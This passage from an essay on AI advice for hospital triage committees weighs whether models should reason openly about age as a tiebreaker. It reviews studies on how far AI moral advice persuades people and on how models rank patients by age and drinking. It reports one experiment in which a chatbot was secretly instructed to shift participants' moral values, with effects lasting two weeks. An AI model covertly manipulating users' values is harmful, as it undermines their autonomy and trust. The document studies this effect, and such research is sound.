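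The Equality Act also protects C's disability more strongly than B's age. If the committee asked for a rule based on QALYs, a flag that called age and disability equally "contested" would omit this difference, which is what the committee most needs to know.

Even the table of rankings could mislead, because readers may treat its rows as votes. B comes last in three of the four rows, and adding Williams's weights, the complete lives system and NICE's severity modifier would make it six out of seven. Whoever chooses which criteria to list can produce almost any majority. The model should explain that B's position depends on whether years lived or years left should count at all, and that listing more ways of counting them doesn't answer that question.

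### A recommendation with a caveat

If the model writes a finished rule that puts B last and adds a paragraph explaining that people disagree, the committee may remember only the rule.

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, give some reason to expect this. Their participants read advice for or against pushing a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley about to kill five people. Among those who knew the advice came from ChatGPT, 70 per cent thought it right to push him after reading advice in favour, and 27 per cent after reading advice against. When the researchers removed the argument and left only the conclusion, the figures were 77 and 23 per cent, not a significant change. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, likewise found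 that telling people a message came from AI didn't make it less persuasive. Neither study tested a caveat about contested values, but in both, people were still influenced by text they knew came from AI.

The influence can also last. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) had 124 people discuss 20 moral dilemmas with a model that argued either from fixed moral rules or from consequences. Participants moved towards their model's outlook, and much of the shift remained two weeks later. If a model always wrote its first draft from the same moral theory, a caveat at the end of each draft might do little to offset months of them.

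A better reply is that the model could write two complete versions of the rule, one with the tiebreaker and one without, and put the warning before both, rather than write one version and qualify it afterward. The committee would then have to choose. The order of the versions might still influence the committee, but several people who argue over a rule for weeks are probably harder to steer than one person who spends five minutes on an online experiment.

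A model that only flags the disagreement is less help to a committee that has read both versions and wants to know which is better. The committee can learn from it that Williams would favour one and that Harris came to favour the other, but would still have to work out for itself whether Williams's reasons survive Harris's objections.

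## The case for an AI that reasons openly about age

A model that reasons openly would help the committee test Williams's reasons against Harris's objections and, if asked, recommend one of the two drafts.

People who favour an AI that reasons openly about age point out that hospitals ration beds whether or not anyone discusses how. The Swedish doctors who wrote "considering age" in patients' records gave relatives no reasoning to dispute. If a hospital instead states that a patient came last because he had already lived for 75 years, his daughter can object that the rule began this year and never gave him priority when he was young.

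Stating the reasons for a decision has exposed bad criteria before. In 1962 *Life* magazine described how a committee in Seattle chose patients for some of the first places on long-term dialysis. The members considered income, marital status and church activity, among other things. Critics could attack these criteria only after learning that the committee had used them.

An adviser can also mislead people by leaving out an argument it knows about. If a human ethicist drafted a rule that left out age and didn't tell the committee that this choice was disputed, the committee would have good reason to feel deceived.

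### Accountability for reasonableness

Norman Daniels, who defends some rationing by age, and the psychiatrist James Sabin proposed a way for institutions to ration care fairly when people disagree about the principles. They called it "accountability for reasonableness". *Accountability for Reasonableness as a Framework* traces it to an article they published in 1997 about American health insurers. Its premise, according to *Does accountability for reasonableness work?*, is that people find it easier to agree on a fair process than on principles. *Adoption of an innovation to repair aortic aneurysms at a Canadian hospital* lists the four conditions that the process has to meet:

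- Relevance: decision-makers rely on evidence and principles that fair-minded people can agree are relevant in the circumstances.
- Publicity: they make their decisions and their reasons public.
- Appeals: people can challenge a decision, and decision-makers can revise it in response to new information.
- Enforcement: a regulator or the institution itself makes sure that decision-makers follow the process.

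*Priority setting in developing countries health care institutions* describes fair-minded people as those who want to cooperate on terms they can justify to each other. Being fair-minded in this sense narrows disagreement but doesn't end it, since Harris and Williams could both be fair-minded and still rank B differently.

The appeals condition is hard to meet in intensive care, because B may die before anyone hears an appeal. The committee would have to publish its draft before a shortage and let patients' groups challenge the rule itself. Even then, B's family might think the rule is wrong. *From General Principles to Procedural Values* distinguishes a right decision from a legitimate one, using the example of a "not guilty" verdict. We can accept that a trial was fair and still believe the defendant did it.

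These conditions apply to the committee, not to its AI adviser, but the adviser can make them easier or harder to meet. If the committee can say only that a model suggested the tiebreaker, it hasn't given B's family a reason they can assess. If the adviser explains its reasoning, the committee can accept or reject each argument and publish those it accepts in its own name.

### Explaining, applying and recommending

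A model can explain the arguments about a criterion, apply a criterion that the user has chosen, or recommend one. If the committee asked only for an explanation of the age tiebreaker, the reply might be:

Defenders of using age as a tiebreaker argue that B has lived 75 years, while A and C have each lived 30. If only one of the three can live, they would save one of the younger two. Harris objects that all three want to go on living, and that each would lose everything by dying. Defenders can accept this and still think B's claim is weaker, because B has already had many of the years that A and C are asking for. Your committee has to decide whether the years a patient has already lived affect their claim to more.

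The committee would learn from a flag that Williams and Harris disagree. This reply also identifies the claim they disagree about, so the members can discuss that claim instead of which philosopher to trust.

Suppose the committee then chooses White and Lo's life stages and asks the model to apply them:

> A and C are in the youngest band (12 to 40) and B is in the third (61 to 75). All three have the same chance of survival, so A and C draw lots and B does not get the bed. This rule would also put a patient of 40 ahead of one of 41, but make patients of 41 and 60 draw lots. If you want to favour only people who have lived far fewer years, you may need to change the bands.

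The model can write this without agreeing with the rule. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, call this ability "steerable pluralism", meaning that the model's answers faithfully reflect a perspective that someone has specified. The committee needs to check that they do, because in one of the areas that *Whose Alignment?* (2026) examined, models reached an organisation's decisions with similar accuracy even though they differed greatly in how well they followed its process. To check that a model applying the life stages isn't really counting years left, the committee could rerun the case with an illness that leaves A one year to live, and A should still draw lots with C.

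A model's explanation of a criterion is also a poor guide to how the model will use it. Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, gave 12 models cases in which one of two patients had harmed their own health, for example by drinking heavily. On a five-point scale of how responsible these patients were for their behaviour, the models' average rating was 4.43 and people's was 4.42. But when they had to allocate a kidney, the models mostly chose at random, while most people favoured the other patient. Nobody had told the models how much responsibility should count, so they weren't disobeying an instruction. A committee that wants a model to use a particular rule should state the rule.

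If the committee asks for a recommendation, the model might reply:

> I would keep an age tiebreaker, but only for large differences. If two patients are less than 25 years apart, I would draw lots. B has had 45 more years than A, and I think that gives A the stronger claim when only one of them can live. The best argument against my view is Harris's point that both would lose everything. I accept that, but I don't think it makes their claims equal. I am less confident about introducing the rule during a crisis, because B never had priority when young. A reasonable committee could choose a lottery instead.

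This advice has a flaw that a committee member could find. Suppose the patients are 30, 50 and 70. The 50-year-old draws lots with either of the others, but the 30-year-old comes ahead of the 70-year-old. The rule doesn't cover what to do when all three need the bed. The committee could repair it by holding one lottery among everyone less than 25 years older than the youngest patient. If the model had replied only "A or C", nobody could have found the problem.

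A recommendation also depends on how someone weighed the arguments. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes MedEthEx, an early program that learned to give advice on medical ethics from the judgements of a single ethicist. It couldn't learn from two ethicists who disagreed, so it could only predict what its own trainer would advise. Today's models learn from far more people, but a committee should still treat a model's recommendation as one adviser's opinion.

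### Students, committees and doctors

A student writing an essay on fair innings mostly needs explanation, and can learn a lot by asking the model to apply the view to difficult cases. A recommendation may help if the student already has a view and wants to debate it. If the recommendation comes first, the student may skip the thinking the essay was supposed to teach.

A policy committee has time to use all three kinds of help. The committee would be wise to ask for the explanation first and the recommendation last, after each member has written down a view.

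A doctor at the bedside has much less time. If the hospital has a published rule, the model can apply it and show which step decides the case, so the doctor can check the result. It shouldn't recommend a criterion of its own, because the hospital wouldn't have published it and B's family would have no time to challenge it. If there is no rule, the model can point this out, summarise each patient's chance of survival, and help the doctor reach whoever has the authority to decide.

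This position allows slightly more than the narrow refusal that some defenders of declining accept, in which a model never uses age to choose between real patients. The difference matters only where a hospital has already adopted an age rule. Refusing to help in that case wouldn't keep age out of the decision, and a tired doctor might apply the rule wrongly without help.

### The full range of reasonable views

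An explanation can mislead by leaving out views as well as by describing them badly. Sorensen and colleagues propose that a model should present every reasonable answer to a question. They call this "Overton pluralism", after the "Overton window", the political science term for the range of ideas the public currently considers acceptable. They count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths of the population" would agree with it. A model asked who should get the last bed would have to include fair innings, life-years, QALYs and a lottery among patients with equal chances of survival. Sorensen and colleagues warn that a badly drawn window can create false balance, and suggest that the model could state how much support each answer has.

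Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, measured how close models come to this. They asked 1,208 Americans to answer three questions each from a set of 60 about politics and values, and then to rate how well answers from eight models represented their own views. The participants also voted on each other's statements, which let the researchers sort them into groups with similar opinions. A model covered a group's view if its members rated the answer at least 4 out of 5 on average. The score for each question is:

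coverage = views covered ÷ all the views that participants held

For instance, the researchers found six distinct views on gun control, so an answer that represented two of them would score 2 ÷ 6, or 0.33. The eight models scored between 0.35 and 0.41 across all the questions. Counting a view as covered if any of the eight models represented it raised the score only to 0.69.

The researchers also calculated a score that gives more weight to widely held views. The models averaged 0.48, below the 0.52 that an answer would get by representing only the largest group on each question. The models therefore missed some common views as well as rare ones, although people in a large group may also disagree about whether an answer represents them. These scores are only a rough guide to how a current model would explain triage, because companies have since released much stronger models and the questions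 covered a range of subjects, such as religion, work and family.

A neutral tone doesn't guarantee broad coverage. On the questions that overlapped with an earlier study of political bias, models that people had judged more neutral tended to cover fewer views, though the comparison included only seven models. A model could, for example, avoid offending anyone by saying "Age is a sensitive issue on which people differ" without presenting either Williams's or Harris's view.

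A model could raise its coverage by listing every view it can think of. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore pairs coverage with validity, the share of the views in an answer that people support or consider defensible. Suppose a panel recognises four reasonable rules for allocating the last bed. If a model lists five rules and three of them match the panel's, its coverage is 3 ÷ 4 and its validity is 3 ÷ 5. Both figures depend on who is on the panel. Health economists would probably include a rule based on QALYs, while disability organisations might not.

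How a committee words its question can also narrow the answer. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026) reports that models covered fewer views when they were given the user's beliefs. A chair who writes "We favour fair innings. What are the arguments?" may therefore get a less complete answer than one who leaves out the first sentence.

### Whether people weigh the reasons

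Critics worry that a committee would adopt a model's view without judging its reasons. Early evidence for this came from Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*. Two weeks after ChatGPT's release in 2022, they asked it whether it would be right to sacrifice one person to save five. It sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. They then recruited 1,851 Americans and showed each of them one of these answers, followed by a dilemma about saving five people from a trolley, either by pushing a stranger off a bridge to stop it or by diverting it so that it kills one person instead.

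Participants found the sacrifice more acceptable when the advice argued for it, and in the bridge dilemma the advice reversed the majority's view. Telling them that the advice came from ChatGPT made little difference. Yet 80 per cent thought they would have made the same judgement without it, while only 67 per cent thought the same of the other participants. As planned in advance, the researchers analysed only the 767 people who could correctly identify both the adviser and the advice. This excluded most of the sample, including many people who may have paid less attention to the advice.

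Later experiments found similar effects. *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) reports two studies with 1,925 people in which ChatGPT's advice influenced decisions about as much as an expert's, though it did not sway every decision. *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) reports that, after reading a model's counterarguments, 32 per cent of participants reversed their judgement about diverting the trolley and 37 per cent about the bridge.

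There is nothing wrong with changing your mind because of a good argument. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) used everyday dilemmas between self-interest and helping others to test whether an AI's arguments were what changed people's minds. Participants trusted human advisers more, but a model's advice persuaded them just as much. Its advice was no less persuasive when it had given poor advice earlier in the experiment. Advice with good reasons was no more persuasive than a bare recommendation, although absurd reasons may have made it less persuasive.

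This is a problem for open reasoning, whose defenders expect people to weigh the reasons. It also fits the later trolley experiment by Krügel and his colleagues, in which removing the argument made no significant difference. But Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, found that reasons mattered a great deal. In their experiment, 165 people heard moral judgements, many of which went against what most people consider right. Some heard them from six actors posing as participants, and others from a supposed AI that was really a researcher playing recordings. The supposed AI had much less influence than the actors when it gave only answers, but about as much when it added a sentence or two of justification.

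Participants who heard the actors often agreed aloud but wrote down something else. Their spoken and written answers differed in 56 per cent of cases, compared with fewer than 3 per cent for participants with the AI that gave reasons. Participants with that AI seem to have been persuaded, or at least not to have been pretending to agree.

The results may conflict because people want a reason only when advice surprises them. The advice in the everyday dilemmas may have seemed sensible without one, while the supposed AI gave reasons for judgements that most people reject. If so, a committee should examine a model's reasons most closely when it recommends something the members would otherwise have ruled out.

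People may also defer to a model because they think it is good at ethics. Danica Dillion and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o's advice with that of Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who writes the *New York Times* ethics column. Scientific American reported that 900 evaluators rated the model's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) tested dilemmas from the same column on 642 people. Before seeing any advice, 73 per cent wanted it from a human. The figure was 53 per cent among people who saw both pieces of advice with their sources, and 46 per cent among those who saw them without. But people can like advice that is wrong, and a reader's private dilemma is very different from a rule about who gets a hospital bed.

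A chatbot's influence on moral views lasted in another experiment too. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, had 53 people discuss short scenarios with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their views. Where it argued for leniency, their average rating of how immoral an act was fell from 7.5 to 7.0 on a nine-point scale, and was 6.8 two weeks later. The participants found this chatbot no more convincing than one that chatted about other things. Ordinary moral discussion can also have side effects, even without such deliberate manipulation. In a second experiment by Lyu and colleagues, with 274 Americans, a model that argued from moral rules strengthened people's attachment to such rules, which in turn made them less willing to support new policies that the model hadn't discussed, such as compulsory organ donation.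 A model that argued from consequences had no such effect on policy views.

Defenders of open reasoning can reply that none of these experiments involved a group debating a written rule for weeks, and that most gave people only one side. They can add that a draft that omits age also influences the committee. Krügel and colleagues considered having chatbots refuse moral questions or present both sides, but doubted that a chatbot would always recognise a dilemma. They preferred teaching people to question the chatbot, for example by asking for alternative arguments. A committee could do this by asking the model to argue against its own recommendation before the vote.

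### When many hospitals ask the same model

A committee that questions the model carefully may still reach the same conclusion as 199 others that questioned it in the same way. *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models* (Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues, 2026) reports five models' yes-or-no answers to 60 short cases in medical ethics, with each case put to each model three times. Different models agreed in 79 per cent of comparisons. Each model gave the same answer all three times in at least 85 per cent of cases, and two did so in every case they answered.

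If 200 hospitals put the same yes-or-no question to one of these models, most would therefore get the same answer. Using several models would add some variety, but less than a committee might hope. Mitsuyama and colleagues didn't put the cases to human ethics committees, so we can't tell whether people would have disagreed more.

This objection applies most strongly to recommendations. If 200 committees read the same explanation of fair innings, they can still weigh it differently. A recommendation gives them all the same answer, and Dickerson and colleagues warn that this can make one option look authoritative when others are just as plausible. That is a good reason for a model to give its view only when a committee asks, and for a national health service not to have all its hospitals consult the same model.

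### Race, religion and where to draw the line

Another objection is that a model willing to reason about whether B's age should count against B would have to do the same for a patient's race or religion. Its developer could reply that age is different, but would need a principle to explain why. The table shows how well three possible principles do this, using English law for the second.

| Criterion and the reason for it | Does it have serious defenders? | Could an English hospital justify using it directly? | Does everyone take a turn? |
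|---|---|---|---|
| Age, because older patients have had more life | Yes | Possibly | Yes |
| Disability, because of a lower quality weight | Yes | No | No |
| Sex, because women tend to live longer | A few | No | No |
| Race, because of a preference for one group | No | No | No |
| Religion, as a sign of good character | No | No | No |

All three principles treat age differently from race and religion, so a model can reason openly about age without having to seriously consider a preference for white patients. The principles differ on disability and sex. Williams's weights can favour men over women, and Singer and his colleagues defended QALYs even though they knew this measure disadvantages disabled patients.

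Whether everyone takes a turn at being disadvantaged by a criterion is a poor test of whether a model may discuss it. A model that followed this test couldn't explain QALYs, and so couldn't help anyone understand how NICE assesses a medicine. The test would also permit bad rules, such as denying intensive care to everyone over 40, because everyone who lives long enough turns 40.

The law gives clearer answers, but they vary by country and change over time. The law can also be badly wrong. A US federal law allowed hospitals built with public money to segregate patients by race until a court struck the provision down in 1963. Discrimination law mostly restricts what hospitals do, so it gives a model little reason to avoid explaining a criterion. It matters much more when a hospital wants a rule it can use right away.

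The remaining test is the quality of the ethical defence, which someone has to judge. Widespread support isn't enough, because a prejudiced population could bring racial preference within the Overton window. Sorensen and colleagues allow for this by letting developers add restrictions, such as safety, but a restriction needs a reason too. The relevance condition supplies one by requiring that people could justify the criterion to each other. A 30-year-old can tell a 75-year-old, "You have had 75 years and I have had 30." The older patient may not accept that this settles the matter but can see why it might count, whereas a white patient could give a Black patient no comparable reason for racial preference.

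This test applies to the reason for using a criterion, so the same criterion can pass for one reason and fail for another. American laboratories used to estimate kidney function with a formula that made Black patients' kidneys look healthier than they were, which delayed some of them from joining the transplant waiting list. Since 2023 the transplant system has required hospitals to credit those patients for the waiting time they lost. The correction considers race, but a hospital can justify it to a white patient by explaining the error. A model that refused to discuss race in allocation couldn't explain the correction to Black or white patients.

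The standard a criterion must meet should also depend on what the user wants the model to do. A model can explain almost any criterion, including why the Seattle committee counted church activity and why that was unfair. Before applying a criterion to real patients, it should check that the law allows it and that the hospital has a reason it could give to the patients who lose out. In C's case, the model can explain QALYs and show the committee that using them ranks C behind A, but it shouldn't recommend that an English hospital make C wait because of a disability.

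Some cases will remain disputed, and the developer will have to decide them. It can meet the publicity and appeals conditions itself by publishing which criteria its model won't apply and why, and by letting hospitals and patients' groups challenge those decisions.

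## How current models treat age in allocation choices

To test how a model treats age, researchers usually describe two people, tell the model that only one can be saved, and ask it to choose. Models mostly choose the younger person, as most people do. But the strength of this preference varies between models, and a small change in the question can change which person a model chooses.

### Younger patients first

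Dickerson and colleagues gave nine models 14 choices about which patient should get a kidney, taken from an earlier study of people. The patients are 18, 32, 55 or 90 years old, have up to two alcoholic drinks a day, and have up to two dependents. In nine of the choices they differ in only one of these features, and in the other five they differ in two or three. Each model made all 14 choices 60 times, giving 840 answers per model. The models, all released in 2024 or 2025, were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B.

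In three of the choices, the patients differ only in age. Eight of the nine models picked the younger patient every time. The appendix lists the ninth, Gemini 2.5 Pro, as always choosing a 55-year-old over a 32-year-old, which contradicts the paper's main text. The next row lists it as choosing a drinker over an otherwise identical non-drinker, so the two rows may be swapped. All nine models always chose a 32-year-old who has two drinks a day over a 90-year-old who doesn't drink.

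The models also always chose an 18-year-old over a 32-year-old, which goes further than several of the age rules that ethicists defend. Harris's threshold, White and Lo's life stages and the complete lives system would all give these two patients the same priority. Bognar's principle would favour the 18-year-old slightly, and so would counting the years each has left. The answers don't show which of these reasons, if any, led to the choice.

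Dependents could outweigh age for some models. Given a choice between a 32-year-old with two dependents and an 18-year-old with none, Gemini 2.0 Flash chose the older patient 97 per cent of the time and Gemini 1.5 Pro 83 per cent. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemma never chose the older patient.

### Age against drinking

In a second experiment, Dickerson and colleagues used eight patient profiles, which make 28 pairs. Each patient was 30 or 70, had one drink a month or five a day, and had either no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission. The researchers ran each model 30 times and compared its choices with those of 289 people. The models and the people ranked the same two profiles highest and the same two lowest.

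They differed over the profiles in between. Only four of the 28 pairs set a young heavy drinker against an old light drinker, but these four show which feature a model puts first. People tended to put age first, though they might choose the older patient if the younger one had also had cancer. Many of the models put drinking first. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose the lighter drinker, regardless of age or health. Both DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, regardless of drinking or health, so a hospital that switched from Llama to DeepSeek would get the opposite answer in all four cases.

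Philosophers call such a ranking lexical, meaning that one consideration decides and the others count only when it produces a tie. The DeepSeek models put age first and considered health and drinking only between patients of the same age, the reverse of White and Lo's rule, in which age only breaks ties. Even the complete lives system, which strongly favours the young, gives weight to prognosis.

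In the main experiment, each model could see its earlier answers, as a person filling in a survey would remember theirs. When the researchers hid those answers, several models changed their top priority.

| Model | What decided between a young heavy drinker and an old light drinker | The same, with earlier answers hidden |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Mostly drinking | Age |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Mostly drinking | Age |
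| Llama 3.3 70B | Drinking | Whoever came first in the question, if equally healthy |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Mostly age | Whoever came first in the question, if equally healthy |

A doctor who asks about each pair of patients in a new conversation might therefore get a different ranking from one who works through a list in a single conversation. Choosing whichever patient the question mentions first is worse than using any of the criteria in this debate, because nobody defends it.

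Dickerson and colleagues also tried cases that had divided people in earlier research. The models gave more weight than people did to the years a patient would gain and the hours the patient would work after the transplant, and less weight to how long the patient had been waiting. Counting years gained uses age indirectly, so a model that never mentions B's age may still put B last.

### The same answer every time

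Across the 14 choices, answers varied much more between people than between repeated runs of the same model. About 17.3 per cent of people's answers went against the majority. For the eight models with published figures, the share of answers that differed from the model's own usual answer ranged from 0.24 per cent for Llama 3.3 70B (2 of 840 answers) to 6.19 per cent for Claude 3.5 Haiku (52 of 840).

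Comparing one model's 60 answers with single answers from many people is the right comparison for 200 hospitals that all consult the same model, even though one person might repeat themselves too. If 200 people each made one of these choices, about 35 would typically disagree with the rest, while the expected number among 200 answers from Llama is less than one.

Newer models may be more uniform still. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compares how strongly models lean towards one side of a moral choice. An early model, Llama 2 7B, was often close to evenly split, while GPT-5.1 and Llama 3.1 70B were usually close to certain. The paper suggests that training on human preferences may cause this by penalising answers that don't commit to a side. A model's certainty is a poor guide to the quality of its reasons, because informed people disagree on these questions.

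Dickerson and colleagues then repeated the 14 choices with a third option, flipping a coin. People used it across all kinds of choices, while the models hardly ever did. Claude 3.5 Haiku used it most among the models, but much less than people did. Changing the third option to "Both patients deserve the kidney", "Both patients are too similar" or "I need more information" made little difference overall. When the models couldn't see their earlier answers, three of them used the coin a little more, always flipping it in one or two of the choices. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, these were choices between patients who differed only in how much alcohol they drank.

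### Why models won't count fault

Hosseini and colleagues tested 12 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and ran seven of them both with and without extended reasoning. The models mostly chose to draw lots, even though they held patients responsible for harming their own health about as much as people did.

In the allocation cases, one of two patients who needed a kidney used to smoke, drink heavily or abuse drugs but had stopped. A doctor expected both to recover equally well and live equally long. Most people (67.6 per cent) gave the kidney to the patient without that history, 3.2 per cent gave it to the other, and the rest drew lots. The models drew lots in 82.6 per cent of trials. They also rated a decision based on the past habit as more unfair than people did (5.6 versus 3.9 on a seven-point scale).

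This was deliberate, judging by the reasoning that five of the models wrote out. In 279 of their answers, a model rated the patient highly responsible but still drew lots. In 97 per cent of these, the model acknowledged the responsibility and then gave fairness as the reason for setting it aside. That percentage is approximate because Hosseini and colleagues sorted the answers mostly by keyword. Among these five models, the stronger ones drew lots in 98 per cent of trials and the lighter ones in 72 per cent.

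The preference for a lottery mostly held when the wording changed. In a check, five models chose "decide randomly" in 79 per cent of answers, and "flip a coin" in 74 per cent when that wording replaced it. The figure fell to 59 per cent for "decline to choose", so the models chose a lottery more readily than they declined to answer. When the researchers put each question to all the models in a separate conversation, the share drawing lots fell from 83 to 64 per cent. One exception was Llama 4 Scout, which never drew lots and almost always favoured the patient without the habit.

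Both kidney studies include drinking, which helps explain why their results differ. In the 28 comparisons, a patient who has five drinks a day might do worse after a transplant, so a model could use drinking to predict the outcome. Hosseini and colleagues stated that the patients had the same prospects. That left fault as the only reason to count drinking, and most models then stopped counting it. Newer training may also explain part of the difference, since only Llama 3.3 70B was in both studies.

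Age could work the same way. Dickerson and colleagues didn't tell their models how long the patients in the 14 choices would live. A model that chose a patient of 32 over one of 55 may have been comparing how many years each had left, and might have drawn lots if both had ten years to live. Hosseini and colleagues warn that their findings may not extend to age or disability. A model might treat C's quality weight as part of the expected benefit and rank C behind A, or treat it as a personal characteristic, like fault, and draw lots between them. The committee would have to test each criterion separately.

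Some evidence suggests that models favour equal treatment more broadly. *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4, on conflicts between values in the care of rare diseases. The models chose justice more often than any other value, most often in the sense of equal distribution rather than distribution by need. Yet GPT-4o always picked the younger of two kidney patients who differed only in age. A model that supports equal treatment when the committee asks about principles could therefore still favour younger patients when asked to choose between individuals.

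### When the expected benefit is the same

A better test of the effect of age itself would hold the benefit constant. *Same Facts, Different Updates* (Gibson, Crosse and colleagues, 2026) came close to this with GPT-5.2, GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Kimi K2.5. It described two patients who would each gain about 20 QALYs if treatment worked. The treatment had an 85 per cent chance of working for Person A and, in one version, 82.5 per cent for Person B, so their expected gains were 17 and 16.5 QALYs. Each model split its recommendation between the two patients as a pair of probabilities.

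The researchers then repeated the question with one added sentence saying that Person A was a younger adult and Person B an older one. The models tended to shift further towards the younger patient, even though the expected gains hadn't changed and the models were instructed to focus on relevant clinical considerations. This looks more like direct use of age than anything in the kidney study, though a model may have treated a gain of 20 QALYs as implausible for an older adult.

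Other details moved the models towards Person B despite B's slightly worse prospects, most strongly when B was the main carer for someone, had a lower income or was a parent. Stating the patients' sex made no meaningful difference. When the gap in expected benefit was 5 QALYs instead of 0.5, added details had no meaningful effect, so the models seem to have used them mainly as tiebreakers. The main experiment can't show whether age alone would have made a model reverse its ranking, because the younger patient also had the better prospects.

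### Self-driving cars

Researchers have tested many more models on the Moral Machine's car dilemmas than on medical cases. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (Ahmad and Takemoto, 2024) tested 52 models on the car dilemmas, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama and Gemma. It measured how much each feature, such as age or sex, changed a model's chance of sparing someone. Human players score about 0.5 for age. GPT-4o scored about 0.2, meaning it spared the young about three times in five, and later versions of GPT-3.5 scored close to zero.

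GPT-4o moderately favored younger people in the car dilemmas, but always chose the younger patient for a kidney when the patients differed only in age. One likely reason is that the car dilemmas also varied factors that affected its choices much more, such as how many people would die and whether they were crossing legally. The setting may matter too, because a doctor choosing a transplant patient has a reason to consider life expectancy that doesn't apply to driving decisions.

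Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, extended the research to 75 model configurations, nearly all from 2024 and 2025. They ranged from 0.27 billion to 1,000 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. (The sizes of the proprietary models are estimates.) Takemoto combined the scores for nine features into a single distance from human preferences:

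D = √[(m₁ − h₁)² + (m₂ − h₂)² + … + (m₉ − h₉)²]

Here m is the model's score for a feature and h is the human score. Larger models' scores were generally closer to human scores, with D falling by about 21 per cent for every tenfold increase in size. Models that reason at length before answering also had closer scores, especially small ones. Takemoto's equation implies that reasoning reduces D by about 20 per cent in a model with 10 billion parameters and about 9 per cent in one with 100 billion.

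The paper analyses each model's total distance from people's choices across all nine features and doesn't separate out the effect of size on age, so its results don't show that larger models favour the young more. Suppose one model matches people on everything except age, where it scores 0.2 instead of 0.5, giving a distance of 0.3. Another matches people on age but is off by 0.1 on each of the other eight features, giving a distance of 0.28. The totals are nearly the same, but the two models treat age very differently. A smaller distance isn't necessarily an improvement, because the players whose choices define it also favoured executives over homeless people.

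### Reasoning, wording and instructions

Turning on reasoning changes few of a model's moral verdicts. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B on 100 moral scenarios, with reasoning on and off. Between 1 and 9 per cent of verdicts changed, depending on the model. The ethical theory given for a verdict changed more often, in 9 to 19 per cent of scenarios. A committee that ran a case with and without reasoning might therefore get the same recommendation based on different theories, which would be a problem if it planned to publish its reasons.

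Ten of Madur's scenarios came in three versions that differed in personal details, such as race, religion, occupation or age. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave inconsistent verdicts in three of the ten scenarios without reasoning and in one with reasoning. GPT-5.5 did so in two without reasoning and one with it. These numbers are very small, and they combine age with other characteristics.

Step-by-step reasoning doesn't always reduce the effect of age. *MedVoiceBias* (2025) tested whether six models that respond to speech would recommend surgery. The patient's age made a significant difference to the recommendations of four models when they answered directly and five when they reasoned step by step, although the average difference fell from 4.9 to 3.7 percentage points. Some of that difference may be sound advice, because age can be a legitimate medical reason to avoid an operation.

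The wording of personal details can strongly affect a model's choice. Gibson and colleagues tried neutral and loaded descriptions of the same circumstances, such as "lower-income background" and "disadvantaged background". With the loaded wording, GPT-5-mini switched to the patient with worse prospects almost every time. They didn't test this with age, so it's unknown whether "a frail pensioner" would fare differently from "an older adult". Whether a model had access to its first answer when it received the new details also made a significant difference in 16 of 32 comparisons across the four models and eight kinds of detail.

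Instructions can also reduce the effect of age, at least in older models. In 2023 Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic asked Claude 2.0 for yes-or-no decisions about applicants for things like loans and visas, and varied the applicants' age, race and sex. It favoured applicants under 60 over older ones. Telling it that discrimination was illegal, or telling it to ignore personal characteristics, greatly reduced the differences. Claude 2.0 is now out of date, and in most of these decisions approving one applicant didn't mean rejecting another. But a hospital can still try the same kind of instruction and measure whether it works.

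A model's role may also affect how it treats age, though these studies don't isolate that effect. Hosseini and colleagues prompted their models as survey participants, while Gibson and colleagues told theirs they were advising a hospital. A model might put age first in one role and leave it out in the other. Testing this would require giving the same model the same patients in both roles.

### From a forced choice to a committee's draft

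Forced choices show whom a model favors when it has to pick someone. They are a weaker guide to what it would write for a committee, because the model can't ask how long each person is likely to live, suggest a lottery unless the researchers offer one, or point out that the law may forbid the choice. A model that favors one age group in a survey might still draft a rule that never mentions age. People's answers also depend on the options, as Bigman and Gray found when they let people choose equal treatment.

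The method also leaves out models that won't answer. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) put Moral Machine dilemmas to a group of models, but content filters prevented tests of GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano. Studies like these can therefore make models look more willing to choose than they are. The paper also let models hand the decision to a person in four other kinds of task, such as approving loans. GPT-5-nano generally handed it over unless its prediction was about 91 per cent likely to be right, whereas GPT-5-mini went ahead at little more than 50 per cent. A committee therefore can't infer one model's caution from another's, even when both come from the same company.

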